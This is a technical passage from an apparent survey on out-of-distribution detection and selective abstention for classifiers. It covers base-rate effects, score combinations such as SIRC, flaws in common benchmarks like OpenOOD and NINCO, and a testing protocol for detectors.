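Energy's average FPR95 of 33% on CIFAR-10 means it caught 67% of OOD inputs at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Suppose such a detector receives 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are OOD. It flags 495 of the 9,900 ID inputs and 67 of the OOD ones, so only 12% of the 562 flagged inputs are OOD. If half of the 10,000 inputs were OOD, the figure would be 93% with the same detector.

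A false alarm can prevent a mistake, because the classifier is sometimes wrong on ID inputs too. If it is wrong on 5% of them, and the detector flags its right and wrong answers at the same rate, about 25 of the 495 false alarms prevent a wrong answer. In total, the detector then prevents 92 wrong answers and withholds 470 right ones. This is worthwhile only if the harm from an abstention is less than 92/562, or about 16%, of the harm from a wrong answer.

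Bates and colleagues also show how to limit the false discovery rate, the average share of flags that are false alarms. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of a batch of $N$ inputs and flags the $k$ lowest, where $k$ is the largest number for which the $k$-th lowest p-value is at most $kq/N$ and $q$ is the tolerated share. To flag 50 of the 10,000 inputs with $q = 20\%$, it needs 50 p-values of 0.001 or less. About 10 ID inputs will have such values by chance, so the detector has to produce them for 40 of the 100 OOD inputs. That takes a much better detector than one that catches 67% at the 5% level, or at least one whose scores separate ID from OOD inputs well at the extreme. It also takes at least 999 held-out examples. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) bounds the actual share of false flags at all thresholds at once,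 rather than the average share at a single threshold.

### Combining unfamiliarity with likely error

A designer usually wants to abstain on familiar inputs that the classifier will get wrong as well as on unfamiliar ones. Let $r$ be the chance that the answer is right if the input is ID, and suppose that answers to OOD inputs are always wrong. The chance of a wrong answer is then

$$P(\text{OOD}) + (1 - P(\text{OOD}))(1 - r),$$

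and the model should abstain when this exceeds $c$, the cost of abstaining as a fraction of the cost of a wrong answer (both measured relative to a right answer). With $P(\text{OOD}) = 0.2$ and $r = 0.98$, the sum is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.216. Under the rewards that Kang and colleagues used to train abstention, $c$ is 0.2, so the model should decline, although neither doubt alone would have exceeded the limit.

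The difficult quantity is $P(\text{OOD})$, which depends on the density ratio $q(x)/p(x)$ between OOD and ID inputs. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derive the best possible rule in terms of that ratio. Abstain when

$$(1 - c_{\text{in}} - c_{\text{out}})\,(1 - r(x)) + c_{\text{out}}\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} > c_{\text{in}},$$

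where $c_{\text{in}}$ is the cost of declining an ID input, $c_{\text{out}}$ is the cost of answering an OOD one, and the remaining weight goes to wrong answers on ID inputs. With $c_{\text{out}} = 0$, this reduces to a threshold on the top class's probability, known as Chow's rule. With $c_{\text{in}} + c_{\text{out}} = 1$, it reduces to a threshold on the density ratio. The simple rule above is another special case, as one can check by writing out $P(\text{OOD})$ with Bayes' rule.

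An MSP threshold alone can rank two inputs in the wrong order for abstention, even if the classifier has learned its own classes perfectly. Suppose foxes appear in deployment but not in training. One blurred picture has a 45% chance of being a dog, 45% of being a cat and 10% of being a fox. Another has chances of 19%, 1% and 80%. A classifier that knows only dogs and cats rescales the dog and cat probabilities to sum to one, so its MSP is 0.50 for the first picture and 0.95 for the second. As the threshold rises, the classifier abstains on the first picture before the second, even though the second is more likely to be a fox and its label is more likely to be wrong (81% against 55%).

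Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, had already proposed a practical combination called SIRC ("softmax information retaining combination"). It multiplies the classifier's doubt by a factor that grows as the features become stranger:

$$C = -(1 - \text{MSP})\left(1 + e^{-b(S_2 - a)}\right).$$

$S_2$ is a second score, such as the negative length of ViM's residual. The method needs no OOD examples because it computes $a$ and $b$ from ID data, where $a$ is the mean of $S_2$ minus three standard deviations and $b$ is one divided by the standard deviation. The factor is 1.05 for an input with an average $S_2$ and 21 for one six standard deviations below average. With an MSP of 0.98, the first input scores −0.021 and the second −0.42. A familiar but ambiguous picture with an MSP of 0.70 scores −0.315, which is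 between the two.

Unlike the optimal rule, SIRC can miss a strange input when the classifier is very confident. It multiplies the classifier's doubt, 1 − MSP, by a factor that grows with the input's strangeness. If the strange input's MSP were 0.9999, its score would be only −0.002, even with a large factor. The optimal rule adds the two terms, so a high enough density ratio leads to abstention however certain the classifier is.

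The table shows Xia and Bouganis's results for a ResNet-50 trained on 200 ImageNet classes. The model misclassified 19% of its ID test images. Each score's threshold accepts 95% of the *correctly classified* ID images. Lower figures are better. The last row uses entropy instead of MSP. Entropy measures how spread out the class probabilities are.

| Score | Misclassified ID images accepted | OOD images accepted |
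|---|---|---|
| MSP | 52.1% | 43.3% |
| Energy | 69.8% | 35.3% |
| ViM | 78.1% | 38.1% |
| SIRC (MSP and residual) | 52.1% | 35.0% |
| SIRC (entropy and residual) | 54.0% | 30.1% |

Energy accepts fewer OOD images than MSP but many more mistakes on in-distribution images. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD, these rates imply that MSP lets through about 1,020 wrong answers and energy about 1,350. If 5,000 are OOD, energy lets through fewer, about 2,430 compared with 2,660 for MSP. Choosing between the two scores therefore requires some idea of how common OOD inputs will be. SIRC is the safer choice, partly because it loses little when its second score is useless. On colonoscopy images, the residual did worse than guessing. ViM, which adds the residual to energy, had an FPR95 about 30 points higher than energy alone, while SIRC's was less than one point higher than that of entropy alone.

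Narasimhan and colleagues applied their rule by substituting existing scores for the two unknown quantities. They measured the average weighted error over all abstention rates, counting an accepted OOD image three times as heavily as an ID mistake. With CIFAR-100 as ID and house numbers as OOD, the weighted error was 0.318 for MSP, 0.270 for the better version of SIRC and 0.204 for their rule with the residual. On ImageNet, the residual version had the lowest weighted error on five of eight OOD sets but did worse than MSP on the other three, and a version that used the length of the features did worse than MSP on all eight. A rule that is optimal in theory doesn't help much when the estimate of $q(x)/p(x)$ is bad, and an additive rule has less protection against a bad estimate than SIRC.

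A better estimate can come from deployment data. Narasimhan and colleagues also trained a network to distinguish ID examples from an unlabelled mixture of ID and OOD inputs, like those a deployed system collects, and corrected for the ID inputs in the mixture. With only 10% OOD images in the mixture, this version had the lowest cost on five of seven OOD sets when the mixture and the test contained the same kind of OOD image. When the kinds differed, the versions trained on ID data alone often did better.

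### When answers to unfamiliar inputs are often right

All of this assumes that an answer to an OOD input is always wrong. That is true for a new class, but often not under covariate shift. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained BERT, a small language model by today's standards, on SQuAD, a dataset of questions answered by selecting words from a Wikipedia passage. The model correctly answered 81% of new SQuAD questions, 40–48% of questions from each of four other datasets, and 18% from a fifth, which used web snippets. Declining every unfamiliar question would have lost many correct answers. If OOD answers are right 45% of the time, the sum in the earlier example falls from 0.216 to 0.2 × 0.55 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.126, which is below $c = 0.2$, so the model should answer.

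The model's probabilities were a poor guide to which questions to decline. Of the answers it gave a probability of 0.6, about 80% were right on SQuAD but only 45% on the other datasets. A single threshold on these probabilities therefore lets through too many answers from new domains.

Kamath and colleagues left the model unchanged and trained a "calibrator", a separate classifier that predicts whether the model's answer is right. Its inputs were the model's five highest softmax probabilities and the lengths of the passage and the answer. Half of its training examples came from SQuAD and half from one other dataset, and the test mixed SQuAD with a third dataset not used in its training. The table gives the share of questions that each method could answer at a given accuracy, averaged over all 20 combinations of datasets.

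| Method | At 80% accuracy | At 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| The same, with outside data added to the model's training | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and outside data | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking of the model's answers | 74.9% | 66.6% |

The outside data helped most when it resembled the test data. When passage length was removed from the calibrator's inputs, the share of questions the system could answer at 80% accuracy fell from 56.1% to 51.7%, so the calibrator had probably learned in part to recognise which kind of source a question came from. When every test question came from a single source, the calibrator had almost no advantage over softmax. These figures use thresholds chosen using the test results, so a designer who fixes a threshold in advance has no assurance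 of 80% accuracy on a new mixture of questions.

Schmaltz (2026), in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations*, builds distance from the training data into the probabilities themselves. The method trains a small network on top of a frozen language model and replaces softmax with

$$p_k = \frac{(2+q)^{d z_k}}{\sum_j (2+q)^{d z_j}}.$$

Here $q$ counts the training examples, starting with the one nearest the new input, that the model labelled correctly and that share the input's predicted label. The count stops at the first example that fails either condition. The factor $d$ falls from 1 to 0 as the distance to the nearest training example grows relative to the distances for held-out data. With two classes and a logit gap of 3, softmax gives 0.953. The new formula gives 0.999 if $q = 100$ and $d = 0.5$, 0.74 if $q = 0$ and $d = 0.5$, and 0.5 whenever $d = 0$. A threshold is then chosen to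 target at least 95% accuracy on each class among the answers the model gives.

Schmaltz trained the method to label film reviews as positive or negative, using the 3.8-billion-parameter model Phi-3.5, and also tested it on social media posts.

| Method | Reviews answered | Accuracy | Posts answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5's own softmax | 98% | 93% | 96% | 78% |
| Softmax of a small trained network | 84% | 99% | 9% | 85% |
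| Distance-aware method | 68% | 99% | 1% | 100% |

The distance-aware method avoided errors on the posts by answering only a few dozen of 4,750. Phi-3.5's own softmax would have accepted about 3,560 correct labels and about 1,000 wrong ones. Which is better again depends on $c$. The method can also be sensitive to its target. On a true-or-false task with a larger model, it found no threshold that met a 95% target, so it declined every statement. With a 94% target, it answered 19% of the statements with 96% accuracy.

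### What happens after the model declines

Schmaltz suggests automating the answers that pass the strict test and sending the rest to costlier language-model tools or to people. The value of $c$ should include both the cost of the fallback and its error rate. Suppose a second model costs 2% as much as a wrong answer and errs on 10% of the inputs it receives, so that $c = 0.12$. If a person costs 15% and errs on 1%, $c = 0.16$. A plain refusal might cost 30% in lost business. The second model looks cheapest, but its error rate must be measured on declined inputs. These are harder than average, and a bigger model may not handle them any better, just as a bigger cat-and-dog classifier is no better at labelling an aeroplane.

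The reason for declining can therefore help the designer choose the fallback. For an ambiguous picture, the system could show both leading labels or ask for another photograph. An unfamiliar picture may need a person or a model with a wider range of classes, and a food classifier that has received a selfie can refuse. A reviewer would need more than nine hours to check the 562 flagged inputs in the base-rate example at one minute each, and may stop looking carefully after finding that 88% of them are ordinary. If the queue is full, the designer has to raise $c$ or add reviewers, because letting the overflow through unreviewed would defeat the purpose of abstaining.

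### When the threshold goes out of date

A new camera or a change of season can shift the scores of ID inputs, in which case the conformal guarantee no longer applies. The share of flagged inputs is easy to monitor but hard to interpret. In the base-rate example, it should be about 5.6%. If it rises to 9%, the share of OOD inputs may have risen from 1% to 6.5%, or the false-alarm rate from 5% to 8.4%. Somebody has to look at a sample of the flagged inputs to find out which.

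Fisher's method, the standard formula for pooling p-values, can raise too many false alarms when used to test a whole day's inputs for drift. It assumes that the p-values are independent, but they all depend on the same held-out set. As *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) illustrates, a chance oddity in that set pushes every p-value in the same direction. Bates and colleagues calculate that a test meant to raise a false alarm 5% of the time does so 20.5% of the time when there are three times as many new inputs as held-out ones and both numbers are large. They also provide a corrected cut-off.

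Human labels can keep the threshold up to date. In *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (2024), a person labels every flagged input and a small random share of the accepted ones. If that share is 2%, each accepted OOD input that the person finds counts as 50. The system uses these labels to estimate the fraction of OOD inputs it accepts, and sets the threshold so that an upper bound on that fraction stays below a chosen limit. Held-out ID data cannot provide this control, but the method can be slow when OOD inputs are rare. In the base-rate example, 33 of the 9,438 accepted inputs are OOD, and a 2% check would on average find fewer than one of them. *ASAT* (2025) extends the method to update the score as well as the threshold. It assumes that the labels are correct, and leaves covariate shift and a full analysis of changing conditions to future work.

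The 5% quantile should not be recomputed from unchecked recent inputs. The resulting threshold would always flag about 5% of inputs, even on a day when half of them are OOD, because the OOD inputs would be part of the reference set. A person should check new examples before they are added to that set. Retraining the network also requires a new threshold, because retraining changes the scores.

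## Testing a detector and the faults of common benchmarks

Designers can seldom collect the unfamiliar inputs that a model will receive in use, so researchers use public datasets instead. They train a classifier on one dataset, such as CIFAR-10, treat another as the OOD inputs, and report AUROC and FPR95 for separating the two. Most of the figures above come from such tests. The tests are easy to repeat, but their results depend on every difference between the two datasets. Pictures of house numbers differ from CIFAR-10 pictures in content, colour and smoothness, and a detector can succeed by responding to any of these.

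### Easy pairs and tuning on the test outliers

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) runs about 40 methods through one set of tests with shared code. It divides the OOD sets for each classifier into a near and a far group. Nearness in meaning is hard to judge with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so for ImageNet it groups the sets by how difficult detectors found them. The table gives AUROC for six post-hoc scores, on a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet.

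| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0% | 90.7% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| ODIN | 82.9% | 88.0% | 74.8% | 89.5% |
| Maximum logit | 87.5% | 91.1% | 76.5% | 89.6% |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6% | 93.0% | 71.1% | 90.2% |
| ReAct | 87.1% | 90.4% | 77.4% | 93.7% |
| ASH | 75.3% | 78.5% | 78.2% | 95.7% |

On ImageNet, ASH beats MSP by 10.5 points in the far group but only 2.2 in the near group. Most of the OOD sets in earlier papers would belong in the far group, so those papers probably overstate how much detectors have improved on difficult inputs. Zhang and colleagues excluded two collections used in the original ODIN tests because the images contain obvious artefacts that make detection trivial.

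ODIN also shows what tuning can do. When Liang and colleagues tuned it on each OOD test set, it beat MSP by a wide margin on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues tuned every post-hoc method on separate outliers, from classes that do not appear in the test sets, and ODIN did worse than MSP on CIFAR-10 in both groups. (The networks and most of the OOD sets differed too, so tuning may not explain the whole reversal.)

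### Outlier sets that contain known classes

An OOD test also assumes that its outliers are outliers. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, checked this by eye for the outlier sets commonly used with ImageNet classifiers. They looked through 400 random pictures from each set for objects from ImageNet's 1,000 classes, ignoring unclear cases.

| OOD set | Pictures showing an ImageNet class |
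|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, easy | 53.4% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Sometimes the labels overlap, as with the Places class "hayfield" and the ImageNet class "hay". In other cases an ImageNet object appears in the image by chance, such as a zebra in the Textures class "striped". Places and Textures are two of the four OOD sets used for the ReAct figures quoted earlier, and the hard Semantic Shift set is still in OpenOOD's near group.

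Known objects in a benchmark's outlier set can reverse the ranking of two detectors. Suppose 60% of the "outliers" show a known object, often in the background. Detector A recognises most of these objects, so it accepts 90% of the contaminated pictures. It also accepts 20% of the real outliers. Detector B misses many of the known objects and accepts 60% of the contaminated pictures and 40% of the real outliers. The benchmark counts every accepted picture as an error, so the measured error is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 20% = 62% for A and 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 40% = 52% for B, although A is better on both kinds of picture.

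In tests with a vision transformer, removing the contaminated pictures from Species lowered FPR95 by 25.6 points for MSP and by 33.2 points for Mahalanobis distance, so the contamination had made the difference between them look smaller. More than 85% of the Species pictures that one strong detector appeared to get wrong contained an ImageNet object.

Bitterwolf and colleagues built a replacement called NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), with 5,879 pictures in 64 classes. They inspected every picture by hand and discarded any that might show an ImageNet class. Their best detector on average, a vision transformer with Mahalanobis distance, still accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, mostly as sea lions, and 84% of the doughnuts, mostly as bagels. A network trained on a larger set of classes labelled 92% of the fur seals correctly, so it is possible to tell them apart. An average over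 64 classes hides failures like these, so they recommend publishing the result for every class.

They also supply 17 sets of simple synthetic images and count a detector as failing if it accepts more than 10% of a set. With one convolutional network, Mahalanobis distance accepted every plain black, white and grey image, while MSP rejected them all. A broken or covered camera might produce such images.

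### New classes or a new style

NINCO's pictures mostly come from outside ImageNet, so they may differ from ImageNet photographs in style as well as content. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, tried to change only the classes. They started from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet's 1,000 classes come, because its pictures went through the same collection process. They then narrowed it down:

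1. Remove the 1,000 known classes and every broader or narrower category. "Frozen dessert" goes because "ice cream" is a known class.
2. Remove all living things, because their categories overlap in ways that the official hierarchy misses. Pictures labelled "herbivore" may show cattle.
3. Remove classes that a coarser reading of the task would include. A classifier that knows only dogs and vehicles may in effect have learned "animal" and "vehicle", which makes it unclear whether a cat is new.
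4. Choose the final classes by eye, then look through the pictures for mislabelled ones.

This left 31,807 pictures in 637 classes. The final visual check took six hours, which is less than a second per picture for one reviewer, so some known objects may remain. Because of the second step, the set also cannot test confusions between similar animals.

The table shows AUROC averaged over 13 convolutional networks. The known inputs are ordinary ImageNet photographs in the first two columns and ImageNet-R images in the third. ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet classes.

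| Score | ImageNet against OpenImage-O | ImageNet against ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-R against ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% | 48.0% |
| Maximum logit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 40.4% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 35.9% |
| ASH-B | 90.1% | 79.5% | 46.2% |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.0% | 59.3% | 36.9% |

When the style matches, ASH-B loses its 5.5-point lead over MSP, and the best of the nine detectors in the study beats MSP by only 0.9 points. In the third column, all nine score below 50%, with MSP the highest, so they are more likely to reject a drawing of a known object than a photograph of a new one.

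The detectors showed the same sensitivity on a single photograph of an ostrich. Energy, ViM and ReAct each initially ranked it above 99% of the ImageNet-OOD pictures. After Yang and colleagues zoomed in on the bird, the network still labelled it an ostrich with 98% confidence, but ViM and ReAct ranked it above only about 61% of the ImageNet-OOD pictures. Scores from untrained networks with random weights also separated blurred photographs from ordinary ones, but not ImageNet-OOD from ImageNet, which suggests that the two collections match in style.

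OpenOOD includes a "full-spectrum" test for this problem. It adds pictures under covariate shift to the ID test set, so a detector scores lower if it rejects them. The added pictures come from ImageNet-R, from a newly collected set of ordinary photographs, and from a set of photographs with 15 kinds of damage at five strengths. The OOD sets stay the same, so a designer can compare the result directly with that of the standard test. Zhang and colleagues report that the test is very challenging for all current methods. The test counts every damaged picture as one the model should answer. A clinic that wants to refuse badly blurred scans would have to move the most heavily damaged pictures to the set of inputs to reject.

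### Does any method win throughout?

No method is best on every benchmark. In the OpenOOD results above, ASH is the best of the six scores on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10, where nearest neighbours is best. Training can matter more than the choice of score. AugMix, which trains the network on blends of altered copies of each picture, raised ASH's AUROC on the near ImageNet group from 78.2% to 82.2%, a bigger gain than switching from MSP to ASH gave.

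Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier varied the network and its training more systematically. They tested 22 scores on a convolutional network, VGG-13, trained with three methods, and on a fine-tuned vision transformer, with five training runs for each combination. They sorted the OOD sets into near, middle and far using distances computed with CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. Pictures of house numbers were middle for CIFAR-10 but far for Tiny ImageNet. For each case, they used statistical tests to find all the scores that tied with the best, rather than naming one winner.

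The leading scores differed between convolutional networks and transformers, and they also depended on the training method. On VGG-13, a method that lets the network assign some probability to abstaining brought Mahalanobis distance and a residual score into the leading group on far inputs. On the transformer, no family of scores dominated on near inputs, a reconstruction score led on most middle ones, and ViM and a residual score were among the best on far ones. Merging middle and far inputs, as the usual two-way division does, hid some of these differences.

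Their results also only partly support using Mahalanobis++ as a default. It beat plain Mahalanobis distance in 93% of comparisons on VGG-13 but rarely ranked in the top group on these small image datasets. On 47 ImageNet networks, it was the best score more often than any other, but in only 34% of cases.

### Testing for wrong answers

A detector can improve on an OOD test without becoming more useful for abstention. Yang and colleagues found that the maximum logit had a slightly higher AUROC than MSP on ImageNet-OOD because it ranked *misclassified* ImageNet photographs higher. It did not rank the new classes lower than MSP did, or the correctly classified photographs higher. Ranking misclassified photographs higher raises the score on an OOD test, but a user would have wanted the model to decline them. When Yang and colleagues counted misclassified photographs as inputs to reject, MSP led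 by 86.9% to 84.1%.

Researchers usually study OOD detection separately from the detection of misclassified ID inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists the latter as a related but different task. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) argue that both fields should use the same test, because their papers state the same purpose of preventing silent errors. They score methods by the error rate among the answers a system gives, averaged over all thresholds. Suppose a classifier gives four answers, and in order of decreasing confidence they are right, right, wrong and right. As the threshold falls and more answers pass, the error rates are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, an average of 14.6%. Ranking the wrong answer last would lower the average to 6.3%. A more accurate classifier would also lower it, so a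 method can't improve its score by making the classifier worse in ways that are easy to detect.

The table gives this average error rate for a vision transformer. The classifier was trained on CIFAR-100 in every row except the second.

| Test inputs | MSP | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 1.4% | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Wildlife photographs from new camera sites | 7.1% | 8.8% | 17.0% |
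| Unseen subtypes of known classes | 7.0% | 8.6% | 15.8% |
| Damaged images | 6.9% | 7.9% | 8.3% |
| New classes, from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 22.6% | 21.9% |

The specialised scores do best only in the last row. Across all their datasets, Jaeger and colleagues found that softmax confidence, sometimes averaged over several copies of the network with random units removed, was best or nearly best on everything except new classes, and no other method consistently beat it. A designer who expects new cameras and poor light should therefore start with MSP, though a specialised score may still be preferable if most of the unfamiliar inputs will be new classes.

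In tests by Bisgin and colleagues, rounding very high probabilities to 1 ruled out strict thresholds for MSP. The rounding also worsens MSP's ranking. Using 64 bits instead of the usual 32 raised the AUROC for catching the transformer's errors on CIFAR-10 from 85.9% to 94.9%. Jaeger and colleagues warn that the rounding may affect published comparisons that use MSP as the baseline.

None of these tests covers an attacker who chooses the inputs. When Fort changed each colour value of 128 CIFAR-10 images by at most 1/255, the AUROC of a strong near-OOD detector fell from 98.0% to 41.3%.

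### Lung cancer slides

Medical results vary as well. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite one benchmark in which no score beat MSP across all sources of error, and another in which feature-based scores did best. Kahya, Chen and colleagues (2026) give a detailed example in *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images*. The classifier distinguishes the two most common subtypes of lung cancer, and the detector has to recognise slides that show something else.

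Kahya and colleagues' detector, ZIO, uses a pretrained model that represents slides and medical text in the same feature space. For each subtype, it averages the features of one example slide and a written description. A new slide's score is its similarity to the closer average. ZIO outperformed 40 other detectors in tests on more than 14,700 slides from five collections.

Its FPR95 was between 6% and 27% on similar-looking cancers from the breast, colon and pancreas. It was higher on melanoma (34%) and cancer of the womb lining (38%), both of which the researchers had classed as far OOD, so cancers that look more different to a pathologist were evidently not always easier to detect. Within the lung, AUROC was about 97% for benign conditions but only 87% for rare lung cancers, where a confident prediction of the wrong subtype might do the most harm.

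The choice of example slide made a large difference. Over 30 random choices, FPR95 on one set of pancreatic cancers averaged 17% with a standard deviation of 15 points, so a hospital that picks one slide per subtype could do much worse than the average. In the lung tests, the known cancers came from one collection and the other conditions from two others, so part of the 97% may reflect how each collection prepared its slides. A further test could check whether the detector still accepts the two known subtypes when their slides come from the other collections.

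### A protocol

1. List the kinds of input the system may receive, and decide for each whether the model should answer. Include ordinary inputs, mild covariate shift, shift severe enough to refuse, near and far new classes, and the output of a broken sensor. If anyone might gain from fooling the model, add deliberately altered inputs.
2. Cross content with source. For the pet classifier, collect known and new animals from the camera that took the training photographs, and known and new animals from a different one. If the detector rejects known animals from the second camera as often as new animals from the first, it is responding largely to the camera. (With text, check that the sources do not simply differ in length.)
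3. Inspect the outliers by eye and remove any that show a known class, as well as any that are unclear.
4. Hold out whole types of outlier for a single final test, as when training with outliers.
5. Compare the detector with MSP on the same network, computed with 64 bits, and repeat the comparison over several training runs.
6. Fix the threshold on held-out ID data before the final test. For each kind of input, report the share the system accepts, the accuracy of the accepted answers and the number of right answers it withholds. Name the worst classes and give the sample sizes. If a detector accepts 10 of 100 outliers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 18%.
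7. Combine the results using the mix of inputs you expect, then try other mixes.

For a system that acts over time, such as a robot, the delay before an alarm matters too. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) reports this delay separately from ranking and from decisions at a threshold.

An invented result for the pet classifier shows what the last two steps add:

| Kind of input | Expected number | Accepted | Accuracy when accepted | Wrong answers |
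|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 9,000 | 95% | 97% | 257 |
| Dim photographs | 800 | 80% | 90% | 64 |
| New animals | 100 | 30% | 0% | 30 |
| Other objects | 100 | 5% | 0% | 5 |

The system answers 9,225 inputs and gets about 356 of them wrong, or 3.9%. With 1,000 new animals instead of 100, the error rate would rise to 6.6%.

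## Whether the scores measure unfamiliarity at all

Li and colleagues argue that many detector failures have the same cause, which is that the scores don't measure what designers use them to measure. Output scores such as MSP mostly reflect whether the network is unsure which known label fits, while distance scores reflect whether the features are unusual. Neither measures whether the input came from a different source than the training data, and Li and colleagues conclude that no adjustment to the formulas can fix this.

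A score can measure something other than unfamiliarity and still be a good guide to it, if the two usually go together. The argument therefore depends on how often familiar inputs are scored as unfamiliar, or the reverse, and on whether better scores or networks would change that.

### Features that the known classes do not require

Training rewards a classifier only for separating its own classes. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to 95% accuracy on three CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, cats and trucks). Separating cats from vehicles does not require features that distinguish cats from dogs. The features the network computed for images of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance.

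Output scores have the same weakness because the logits are computed from the features. A smaller network trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks with about the same confidence as it did real trucks.

A network with two or three classes is an extreme case, so Li and colleagues also tested four networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. For each OOD set, they trained a linear classifier to separate the features of ID pictures from those of OOD pictures, then tested it on held-out pictures. This "oracle" uses information that no real detector has, but it still made errors on the harder sets, such as ImageNet-OOD.

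They call the oracle's remaining error irreducible, which is too strong. The oracle is a linear classifier, so it can only draw a flat boundary. If ID features formed a ball and OOD features a shell around it, no flat boundary would separate them, but distance from the centre would separate them perfectly. The oracle's error is a useful estimate of how much information the features lack, but it isn't a proven minimum.

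### Features that are present but hard to pick out

The oracle did much better than Mahalanobis distance, so the features often contain information that the distance score doesn't use. To find out why, Li and colleagues kept only the 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions along which the ID and OOD features varied most, picking the number that worked best on the OOD set. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. For the vision transformers, it closed nearly all the gap to the oracle.

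In the earlier example with 768 independent features, AUROC is only about 64% for OOD inputs that add 20 to the squared distance. If someone knew which 32 directions contained the difference and measured distance only in those, the standard deviation of an ordinary input's squared distance would fall from 39 to 8, and AUROC would rise to about 96%. If they picked 32 directions that didn't contain the difference, AUROC would be 50%.

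ID data alone are not enough to choose which directions to keep. With one of the transformers, the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made it harder to detect textures and iNaturalist pictures of plants and animals. Combining scores does not solve the problem either. Adding MSP to Mahalanobis distance helped some networks on textures but gave no clear advantage on the other two sets.

Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found a similar gap in 19 settings that included documents and text. A linear classifier given labelled OOD examples reached an AUROC of 87% to 100%, and no detector fitted to ID data alone closed the gap. The gap varied in size. With résumés as the unfamiliar class, the linear classifier reached 99.2% and the best ID-only detector reached 88.8%. With newsgroup posts about Mac hardware, the linear classifier reached 88.2% and no ID-only detector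 exceeded 60%.

### Doubt about the label

Networks are less certain about ImageNet photographs that fit several labels, so output scores do not reliably separate them from images of new classes. Li and colleagues observed this even in DINOv2 ViT-G/14, a very large transformer pretrained on internet images.

Output scores can also fail to flag unfamiliar pictures. They did little better than guessing at separating the "striped" pictures in the Textures collection from in-distribution pictures, because networks were equally confident about both. Errors in the benchmark may explain part of this failure, since Bitterwolf and colleagues found a zebra, which is an ImageNet class, among the striped pictures.

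Li and colleagues measured FPR95 for 14 ImageNet networks on three OOD sets. The average was 66.5% for MSP and over 60% for the maximum logit, energy and entropy. The rates differed widely between the sets. On Textures, the maximum logit averaged about 49%, so it rejected roughly half of the pictures. That is poor for a safety check but far better than the 5% that a random score would reject at the same threshold.

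### Why more familiar data can make things worse

Bayesian methods seem to offer a way out, since they measure a network's doubt about its own weights $\Theta$. The total uncertainty about a label $Y$, measured as entropy $H$, has two parts:

$$H\big(\mathbb{E}_\Theta[p(y \mid x, \Theta)]\big) = \mathbb{E}_\Theta\big[H(p(y \mid x, \Theta))\big] + I(Y;\Theta)$$

The first part is the average uncertainty of the individual networks that fit the training data. The second is their disagreement with one another, which should be large for unfamiliar inputs.

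More ID data rule out more of these networks, so the disagreement shrinks. In the earlier one-dimensional example, a weight variance of 9 limited confidence to 0.831 at $x = 10$, far from the training data. If ten times as much data reduced the variance to 0.9, confidence at that point would rise to 0.993. With a hundred times as much, it would exceed 0.9999. All the new data lie near $x = 1$ and $x = -1$, so $x = 10$ is no more familiar than before.

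Li and colleagues trained a Bayesian last layer on a ResNet-18's features to recognise aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training data, the uncertainty about the weights shrank and OOD detection got worse, approaching the performance of an ordinary network.

The argument has a limit that they do not stress. Data reduce uncertainty only about weights that affect the training examples. If a feature is zero in every training picture, more such pictures cannot determine its weight, so an input that activates the feature can still cause disagreement. But if the network gives a dog the same features as a cat, the dog activates nothing new, and uncertainty in the last layer cannot reveal that it is unfamiliar.

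### What ID data can and cannot teach a detector

These experiments leave open whether a better method could succeed. Fang, Li and colleagues studied what any method can learn from ID examples alone in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022). They call OOD detection learnable for a family of ID and OOD distributions if, given enough ID examples, a single algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the lowest achievable error on every member of the family.

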